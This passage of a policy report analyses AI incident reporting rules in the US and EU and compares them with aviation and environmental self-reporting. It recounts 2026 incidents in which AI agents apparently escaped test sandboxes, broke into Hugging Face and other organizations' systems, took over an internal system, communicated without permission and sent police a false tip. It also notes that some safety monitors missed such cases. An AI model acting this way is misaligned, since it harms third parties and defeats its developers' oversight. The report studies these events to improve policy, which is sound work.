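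This judgment rests on limited access, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and they said they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the review. When a company can block criticism, readers should be more suspicious of praise than of criticism that gets through. METR's separate investigation of the four hacking incidents should provide better evidence, because the agreement allows METR to see transcripts and talk to employees.

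Anthropic has improved its monitoring since the period the risk report covers. In August it introduced software that can block a suspicious action during a test and alert a person. In a trial on records of the first three incidents, this software reliably caught the behavior. Another set of new monitors, which check transcripts afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that concerned Anthropic most. Both trials used incidents the company already knew about, so they may overstate how well the monitors would catch a new kind of failure.

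Better monitoring would probably have helped Anthropic more than OpenAI. Anthropic had records of incidents in its files that nobody had read. OpenAI received an alert on June 27 and its staff investigated it, but no rule or person required them to stop the test.

### Incidents that nobody volunteered

The first table includes only cases from organizations that published their own accounts, so it can miss incidents like Google's. In May, Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular, the firm that ran Anthropic's tests. Google confirmed this in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). TechSpot headlined its article *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026).

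About four months passed between the breaches and the newspaper report. Whether that was mostly detection delay or publication delay depends on when Google learned of the breaches. If it knew in May, it was silent for nearly the whole period. Irregular began its own investigation after Anthropic contacted it on July 27. If Google learned of the breaches only through that investigation, it was silent for seven or eight weeks at most, which would still be longer than any publication delay in the table.

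Without the *Journal*'s report, voluntary disclosure of these 2026 test incidents would look much more reliable than it was, and there would be one less piece of evidence that the problem at Irregular affected more than one developer.

Anthropic was much slower to publish a different kind of incident. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors at data-labeling firms were using its models without authorization. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned about it from the company's risk report, published on August 14, 106 to 135 days after the outsider alerted the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the day after publication, gives the release date and notes that the report also disclosed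 an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safety filters, which the company hadn't noticed earlier.

The contrast with the hacking incidents is large, given that Anthropic handled both within a few months. The company publishes risk reports every three to six months, so an incident discovered just after one report may go unpublished until the next. By October it had begun publishing separate, more frequent reports on its models' behavior, which should shorten this delay for the incidents it chooses to include.

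An average delay for the industry can't be calculated from five published cases, partly because there are so few and they influenced one another. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and the January incident came to light during preparations for METR's investigation of that review's findings. If Hugging Face had missed the breach and OpenAI had ignored one more alert, several of these incidents might still be unknown.

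The cases are also a poor basis for ranking developers. Anthropic has the most entries in the table, but it also searched 481 million transcripts. It urged other developers to do similar reviews. Any that declined would have fewer incidents to disclose and might appear safer. Tesla's crash counts have the same problem.

These cases suggest that victims cannot be relied on to notice an incident. Hugging Face detected its breach, and the software maintainer in AISI's case refused the malicious code, but the Philadelphia police and the first two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. For incidents that victims miss, the developer's transcripts may be the only evidence that anything happened, and they were of no use until the developer searched them.

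## AI incident reporting laws and what they missed in 2026

On January 1, 2026, a California law known as SB 53 began requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July, state officials said the breach didn't meet the threshold for a report, as Pho wrote in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. All three states define an incident in essentially the same way, and Fischer and Presta concluded in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no escape by an AI agent so far had clearly met that definition. The European Union's rules are broader, but lawyers disagree about whether they covered the breach.

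### Who must report what, and when

The table compares the state laws with two sets of EU rules. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Code of Practice describes how developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can comply with the Act. The California entries come from the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The Code of Practice entries come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff. Article 73's definition of an incident comes from DLA Piper (2025), and its deadlines come from *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a compliance guide.

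| Rule | In force | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
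| EU AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 at the earliest | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law | 15 days from awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for the most severe cases |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

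SB 53 requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report incidents, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, or about 18 hours of revenue for a company just over that threshold. In the EU, failing to report can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

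A California developer reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report has to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The statute doesn't require the date of discovery, although the 15 days run from it, so the office may be unable to tell whether a report is on time. (NHTSA has the same gap in its recall data.)

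The public won't see these reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. Starting in 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with the companies' names removed. It may also pass individual reports to other state agencies or the federal government.

SB 53's reporting section doesn't require a developer to notify the organization its model harmed, either. If the law had covered the false murder tip, Anthropic would have had to report it to California but not to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI was slower in another case Fischer and Presta describe. After discovering that one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, it waited a month to tell the government, then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before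 finishing its investigation.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the breach with the states' shared definition, which has four parts. An incident has to fit only one of them.

| Part of the definition | Did the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes death or injury | No |
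| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Unclear |

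The part of the definition about losing control didn't cover the agents' escape because they didn't injure anyone, though most people would call the escape a loss of control. The thresholds are so high that if a model caused $900 million in damage without hurting or deceiving anyone, its developer wouldn't have to report it. Arnold and Llerena add that governments would learn of a disaster with dozens of deaths anyway, so reports limited to such events would give them little new information.

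The remaining possibility is that the incident counts as deception, because the agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete their test with stolen answers. But they may just have used every available means to solve the task, and OpenAI's first account didn't establish whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

The law also excludes behavior that a test was designed to elicit. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the breach as excluded because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability at the time. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to produce an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and a test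 of hacking ability isn't obviously one of those.

The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk. The breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths. It showed that the models could carry out a sophisticated attack without human direction, but most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the law arguably didn't require a report, and state officials took the same view. That seems a fair reading of the statute, but it's a poor result for a law meant to inform the government about dangerous failures.

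It also means other developers could probably stay silent legally. Soon after the breach, KQED pointed out that the lack of similar disclosures from Google and others didn't mean they had no such incidents. At the time, Google had an undisclosed case from May.

### Knowing the risk before reporting it

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition is circular. A developer often can't tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether an incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe, until someone has investigated. Incident reports are supposed to produce that information, but these laws require a report only once the developer already has it.

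The deadline makes the problem worse. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a developer that is still deciding whether its incident is critical can argue that the 15 days haven't started. As in the earlier example of the engineer and the committee, the period starts only after an internal decision, and an AI company could reasonably never make that decision.

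Reporting rules don't need to make companies decide first whether an event makes a future disaster more likely. In other industries, drug companies must report reactions even when they doubt their drugs caused them, and robotaxi companies must report crashes whether or not they suspect a defect.

The narrow definition also weakens protection for employees who might report an incident. According to Kodama and Chen, SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage risk if they report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Other employees in California are protected if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. But if an incident isn't reportable, a company doesn't violate SB 53 by keeping quiet about it. To be protected, an ordinary engineer who reported the incident to the state would have to show that the company had broken some other rule.

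### Europe

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act's safety requirements generally cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines in days. Companies that sign it also agree to send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include a root cause analysis. Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

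OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta think it's unclear whether the company had to. The EU AI Act's own definition of a serious incident is close to the list for Article 73 in the table above, and the breach didn't kill anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure or obviously cause serious harm to property. Under the European Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the breach was reportable but warned that future incidents might not be.

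Unreleased models are one likely gap, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Hugging Face breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act didn't apply, even though developers tend to test such models with fewer safeguards.

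The EU's main advantage over California may be that its regulator can request information from companies. In October 2026, two months after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their summer incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes that report, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Arnold and Llerena want US authorities to have investigative powers too, since officials often can't know which details they need until after an incident.

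Article 73 will add a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the provider must report once it knows of a serious incident and finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Some recognition delay is still possible because the provider must judge the cause before the duty applies, although "reasonable likelihood" is a much lower standard than proof.

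These duties don't apply yet. An amendment to the Act that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For now, the AI Act's reporting duty in practice covers general-purpose models, and a company whose hiring software fails badly can generally wait to report it.

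### Companies that use someone else's model

Most organizations that use AI didn't develop the model. The EU calls them deployers. They may see a failure well before the developer does, especially if the model runs on their own computers.

Under the AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must notify the provider immediately, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide*. Public authorities that deploy such systems must also report directly to regulators. The postponement affects these duties too, because they concern high-risk systems. If an incident exposes personal data, the 72-hour rule in the EU's privacy law already applies.

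US states require even less of deployers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. If a bank discovers that its agent, built on another company's model, has broken into a supplier's systems, SB 53 does not require the bank to report it. The bank can volunteer a report, as any member of the public can, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports and may ignore the rest.

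If an AI agent steals customers' personal data from a company, state breach laws may require the company to notify those customers, even though SB 53 doesn't require the agent's developer to report the theft. Hugging Face said in July that it didn't yet know whether the agents had taken customer data.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that laws about the biggest developers miss a growing share of the danger. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device. Developers can't search transcripts stored on other people's computers, so requiring developers to report incidents wouldn't reveal such an attack. Matias and Zhang want independent reporting of incidents involving open models and agents. This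 would depend on victims and security researchers, but several victims in 2026 hadn't noticed that anything was wrong.

### Why legislators chose narrow triggers

Legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill. They limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits. Anthropic supported the bill. After the changes, two technology trade groups still opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

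The political argument for accepting this was strong. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, the year before. CSIS compared six state bills with international rules and found that the strictest approaches had failed while more modest ones became law. In 2025 the alternative to a narrow reporting rule in California may have been no rule. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED soon after the breach that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September he was saying it had been a mistake to choose the narrower law, according to Pho.

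There are also practical reasons for a narrow trigger. The automated stage of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts but led to no new serious cases. If a rule required a report for every transcript that monitoring software flagged, the state would receive millions of reports, almost none of them about serious incidents. Regulators can also miss a pattern in reports they already have, as NHTSA did with GM's ignition switch.

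A broad trigger could also discourage companies from searching as thoroughly as Anthropic did. A developer facing a fine for each unreported incident may keep fewer records or review fewer of them. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with duties that apply only when a company does a risk assessment, since the company can avoid them by skipping the assessment.

Another argument for restraint is that nobody yet knows enough about AI's risks to write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that acting early may lock in ineffective policies, while acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the law makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later policy. But it says California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about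 serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works for the state office that receives reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Uncertainty is a good reason to hesitate before restricting what developers can build, but a much weaker reason to limit incident reports, because the reports would reduce legislators' uncertainty. The burden also depends on what a report must contain, as Arnold and Llerena point out. California requires only a few short items, so a wider trigger would add little work for a developer. Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures and let companies combine or anonymize routine reports. That answers most of the objection about the burden on developers, though the state would still need staff to read the reports.

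### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026, a month after it announced the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major AI company to request changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposes defining these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

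This definition would be an improvement because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt, and a developer wouldn't need to assess catastrophic risk before deciding whether to report. It also closely matches the incident that OpenAI had already disclosed. It gives mixed results when applied to other cases from 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the visa case.

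| Incident | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes | They used stolen credentials to reach a private database |
| Anthropic's model reaches an outside organization's database | Yes | The database held real data |
| An agent in AISI's test tries to add malicious code to a public software project | Unclear | A maintainer rejected it, but the code might have exposed users' data |
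| OpenAI's agents take control of one of its internal systems | Probably not | The system didn't belong to a third party |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false murder tip | No | It didn't break through any security controls |
| Anthropic's model files 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department | No | It used a form on a live public website |

The most important omission is the takeover of OpenAI's internal system, which its staff discovered on July 5, six days before the Hugging Face breach began. If SB 53 had covered the takeover, OpenAI could have waited until July 20 to report it, after the breach had ended. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by July 8, three days before the breach began. A state official might not have acted on the report, but OpenAI would at least have had to explain why it had resumed its cyber tests the day before.

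The example suggests that a shorter deadline helps only if early warnings have to be reported. Replacing California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour one wouldn't have produced an earlier report about OpenAI's models, because no report was due.

### Other proposals

In September, Governor Newsom ordered a state agency to recommend changes to AI safety law by November 16, including a wider definition of critical safety incidents (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). Under the order, the definition should include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported.

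The recommendations followed on November 18. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they would expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Two weeks later, Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom was planning another order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster. None of this has changed what developers must report, because the definition is in a statute that the legislature has to amend.

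A definition based on loss of control would cover the Hugging Face breach, but it could cause new disputes about what the phrase means. Anthropic could say that it never lost control of the model that filled in the police form, because it could have stopped the model at any time had it noticed. Arnold and Llerena therefore think that loss of control should be enough to require a report but shouldn't be necessary. They would also include events that were unexpected, that showed advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that revealed a failure of safety or security. "Unexpected" is also vague, but a developer can usually tell within a day that an event such as its model attacking another company was unexpected.

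GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes extending reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Both changes would help cover the July 5 takeover. To encourage early reports, it recommends testing a safe harbor, which would give some legal protection to companies that report candidly. This would address the worry that a broad rule punishes the developers that search hardest for problems.

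GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, and to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies the same weakness in the state laws, which require a report but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Anthropic found its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts, and the incident might never have been discovered if Anthropic had deleted them after six months.

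Arnold and Llerena are less strict about deadlines than about definitions. They think only the most severe incidents need a rapid response, and companies could report many others, including the Hugging Face breach and incidents like it, more slowly. If a quick report would interfere with stopping an incident, they suggest a simple notice followed by a fuller account. The July 5 takeover is a reason to require at least the simple notice within days, because people who discover a warning sign can't know how soon something worse will follow.

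### Federal rules and existing law

No federal law clearly requires developers to report AI incidents, according to Fischer and Presta. In October 2026, a White House task force on AI said developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put a defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training, according to Hoefer. "Immediately" is the shortest deadline anyone has proposed, but Congress hasn't made it law. Companies will also need to know what counts as an incident.

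An early version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have overridden three state laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315) on incident reporting, transparency and audits, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The article warned that if a court struck down the federal requirements, the ban on state rules could survive, and developers might then have no reporting duty. The revised bill wouldn't override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but it hasn't passed.

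SB 53 already lets developers follow a federal incident reporting standard instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services designates one. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates SB 53. Federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California, for companies that choose it, without a vote in Congress.

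Other laws may expose incidents after the fact. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Subpoenas can uncover what employees knew and when, as the GM investigation did, but they don't set a deadline for reporting the next incident. Criminal law is less promising. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorized access, which is hard to show if a model acted without instructions.

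Since its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, Anthropic has also had to disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of finding it material. That rule mainly covers attacks that compromise a company's own systems or data, so a break-in by Anthropic's model at another organization might not count. Even if it did, the damage might be too small to matter to investors. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A loss of $1 billion, the amount that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, would be less than 0.06% of that. Lost customers or a government ban could cost far more, so a serious incident might still be material, but Anthropic would make that judgment itself.

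## Designing a reporting rule for AI developers and deployers

California gives developers of the most powerful AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. The shorter deadline would have made little difference in 2026, because most of the delay came before a developer had noticed an incident or realized its importance. A useful rule therefore has to do more than shorten the deadline.

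### What each feature can do

The table lists the features of a reporting rule and the delay each could shorten. The ratings are judgments based on the record in drugs, devices, finance, data breaches and vehicles.

| Feature | Delay it can shorten | Strength of the evidence | Value for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that doesn't require a judgment about risk | Recognition | Moderate, mostly from cases such as GM's | High, since state laws didn't clearly cover the Hugging Face breach |
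| Clock that starts when any employee knows | Recognition | Moderate, also from cases | High, because logs carry dates |
| Shorter deadline | Reporting | Fairly good for company filings, unclear for data breaches | Low, since most known reports came within days of discovery |
| Duty to search records | Detection | Thin, mainly Anthropic's own searches | High |
| Parallel reporters | Detection and recognition | Good that they expose more failures, weak on how much sooner | Limited, unless victims can recognize an AI agent |
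| Publication | Publication | Moderate, from device reports that FDA kept secret | High, with some details held back |
| Penalties | Recognition and reporting | Weak, because regulators seldom impose them | Limited without inspections |
| Protection for those who report | Detection and recognition | Good on the number of reports, weak on their speed | High for employees, less certain for companies |

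The deadline has the best statistical evidence, which comes from the SEC's switch to four business days. But a deadline shortens only the reporting delay, which was a small part of the total wait in the Philadelphia police case.

The evidence on triggers and starting points comes from individual cases, but the cases are consistent. Staff at GM, Yahoo and OpenAI all had evidence of a failure for weeks or years before their organizations treated it as something to report. An early starting point should also be easier to enforce for AI than for cars, because a log can show the minute a model left its test environment, while investigators at GM had to reconstruct who had said what at meetings years earlier.

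The developer usually holds those logs, though, and somebody has to read them. The oldest logs from the tests in which Anthropic's models entered other organizations' systems went unread for months. Anthropic explained in July that those tests ran without the monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse of its released models.

Parallel reporters are harder to find for AI. A hospital knows whose pump has failed, but the Philadelphia police could not tell that a message in their spam folder came from an AI model. A rule could require test agents to label their web traffic with the developer's name and a contact address. This would work mainly for accidents, because a model evading detection would remove the label. Outside testing companies could also serve as parallel reporters. Irregular ran tests for both Anthropic and Google, so it was in a position to warn one client about a fault that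 had affected the other.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

US aviation has offered limited immunity to people who report promptly since the 1970s. For example, a pilot who drifts below an assigned altitude without consequence can send an account to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, such as from a controller, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine a pilot who reported promptly or suspend their license.

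FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions. The violation has to be inadvertent, and it can't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot has to prove that they sent the report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. NASA returns a stamped slip as proof and removes the names from the report. FAA can't use the report for enforcement, but NASA passes on accounts of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

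FAA had offered immunity before this system existed. In its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the agency said that fear of punishment might be keeping people from reporting near collisions, and it promised not to punish anyone involved in one that was reported. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, and reports then fell so far that it abandoned the program. But FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the immunity to the end of 1971, which conflicts with Eisenbraun's timeline. Reports may have collapsed later, but without firm dates or counts the episode is weak evidence.

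In 1975, FAA started a program that already waived punishment, but most aviation groups distrusted the agency and opposed the program. FAA then arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead, and their number rose about tenfold, according to Eisenbraun. Because the waiver came before the increase, having a recipient with no power to punish probably mattered at least as much as the waiver. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes later growth from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000.

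Some of these reports led to fixes before anyone was hurt. On a moonless night near Las Vegas, controllers told a pilot he could descend to 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. He landed safely and sent a report. It was the second report of the same problem, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. Neither pilot would have had anything to report under a rule that covered only failures that caused injuries.

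This doesn't show how much the system reduces accidents or delay. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, noted that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program to evaluate the system. The 10-day condition gives pilots an obvious reason to report quickly, but nobody seems to have compared how quickly they report with and without it.

The waiver also made enforcement harder. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing it. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and immunity had blocked another 116. One airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Representative John Burton replied that 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't asked NASA in time whether a report existed.

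In aviation, an incident report at first protected everyone involved, but after 1979 it protected only the person who filed it. Each pilot in a cockpit therefore has a reason to report, whether or not the other does. An AI rule that protected only the filer could give both a developer and the outside company that runs its tests the same reason to report.

### Companies that report themselves

Pilots who report are protecting their own licenses, whereas a company usually decides whether to report an AI incident. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s Audit Policy is a closer comparison. Since 1995 it has reduced fines for companies that disclose their own violations. A company that finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60 can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It may still have to pay back what it gained from the violation.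 Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to accept this offer and disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. The reduced fines were available to other facilities too, so leniency alone can't explain the difference. Some of it could reflect regulators' choice of targets, since they tend to inspect facilities with more violations to disclose. An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review about other research by Short similarly concluded that monitoring did more than threats to make companies keep their promises to police themselves.

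The violations that companies disclosed under the policy were mostly minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared them with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures in reporting and record-keeping made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17.0% of the others. In one batch of 600 disclosed violations, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which hadn't told local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Proposed fines, before any reduction, also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious.

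An AI developer that could choose what to report might likewise disclose a late safety document but not a model that had entered someone else's database. Leniency therefore works better as a reward for obeying a mandatory rule than as a substitute for one.

Still, disclosure can be a sign of better behavior. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators inspected self-reporting facilities less often, and that these facilities later improved their environmental performance and their compliance with the Clean Air Act. Companies chose whether to disclose, so some may have been improving already. An AI regulator could reasonably inspect a candid developer less often, but it would be unwise to stop altogether, because the prospect of inspection seems to strongly encourage disclosure.

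### Immunity or penalty

Immunity lowers what an organization pays if it comes forward, which increases the extra penalty for having waited. Immunity achieves nothing if there is no chance of exposure, and very little if the original fine is small.

If the weekly chance of exposure is 2%, a promise to waive California's maximum fine of $1 million adds only $20,000 to the expected cost of each week of silence. Bad publicity may worry a developer much more, but the state doesn't control that.

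Pilots face a much higher chance of detection. Flying's *Is the FAA After Your Ticket?* advises them to file reports promptly because automated systems now catch more of their mistakes, sometimes without a controller telling the pilot. Filing helps protect pilots when the FAA may already know about a mistake. An AI developer whose logs nobody else can read needs that protection less, so a rule that offers immunity must also provide for inspections.

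Penalties can also discourage a company from looking for failures. The brewer Coors checked its Colorado plant and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then used the company's findings to seek more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and colleagues say the state would never have known about the violations otherwise.

Suppose an AI developer has one undiscovered incident in its logs. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding it and the fine would then be $10 million, the expected cost of not looking is $1 million. If the fine for an incident the company finds and reports itself is $2 million, even a company that reports every incident it finds will save money on average by leaving the logs unread. The state can change that by waiving the $2 million fine, or by inspecting often enough to raise the chance of discovery to 40%, which raises the expected cost of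 not looking to $4 million.

Immunity suits honest mistakes and near misses, because outsiders may never hear about them otherwise and the company has little to gain from continuing them. Deleted logs, false reports and deliberate concealment need penalties, because leniency would reward the behavior the rule is supposed to stop. In Stafford's (2008) model, lenient treatment increased auditing and the disclosure of inadvertent violations, but under reasonable conditions companies could also use self-reporting as a substitute for compliance.

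Some of aviation's reporting rules don't transfer well to AI. Most pilots can meet a requirement of five years without a violation, but a developer running millions of tests could lose its immunity after one mistake and then have no reason to report the next. It makes more sense to withhold immunity from a developer that failed to fix the cause of an earlier incident. Removing names from reports also protects one pilot among many thousands much better than it protects one of a handful of frontier AI companies.

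For employees, the main threat is usually the employer. An engineer who left a test connected to the internet may fear losing their job more than a state fine, and a waiver from the state wouldn't protect that job. Employees need protection against dismissal and a confidential way to report to someone outside the company. NASA's experience suggests that whoever receives the reports should have no power to punish them.

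### Running the rules over the dates of 2026

The false murder tip in Philadelphia shows how much more a duty to search could achieve than a shorter deadline. The table assumes that Anthropic would have used all the time each rule allowed and, in the third row, that it would still have taken nine days to tell the police.

| Rule | Anthropic finds the tip | Police hear about it | Days after the tip |
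|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | September 28 | October 7 | 81 |
| Notice within 72 hours of discovery | September 28 | October 1 | 75 |
| Log review within 30 days | August 17 | August 26 | 39 |
| Both | August 17 | August 20 | 33 |

The 72-hour deadline alone saves six days, and the log review saves 42. These dates depend on a trigger that covers a false submission to a public website, a requirement that reports also go to the police, and a review that catches the tip. The review could have missed it, since Anthropic's AI reviewers overlooked one set of transcripts in July. If a review had an 80% chance of finding the tip, and Anthropic otherwise found it on September 28, the police would have waited about 41 days on average with both rules in place.

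Earlier notice would have let the police discard the tip sooner, but the tip had already gone to spam. The larger benefit might have been at Anthropic, which shut down the testing process when it discovered what had happened. If that process was still running in August, a review could have stopped it up to six weeks earlier.

How a reporting rule would apply to OpenAI's case depends almost entirely on what triggers the duty to report. OpenAI's staff had seen three warning signs by the time the Hugging Face breach began on July 11.

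| What staff saw | Date | 72-hour deadline | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Around May 26 | May 29 | 43 days |
| A security alert traced to a cyber test | June 27 | June 30 | 11 days |
| Agents in control of an internal system | July 5 | July 8 | 3 days |
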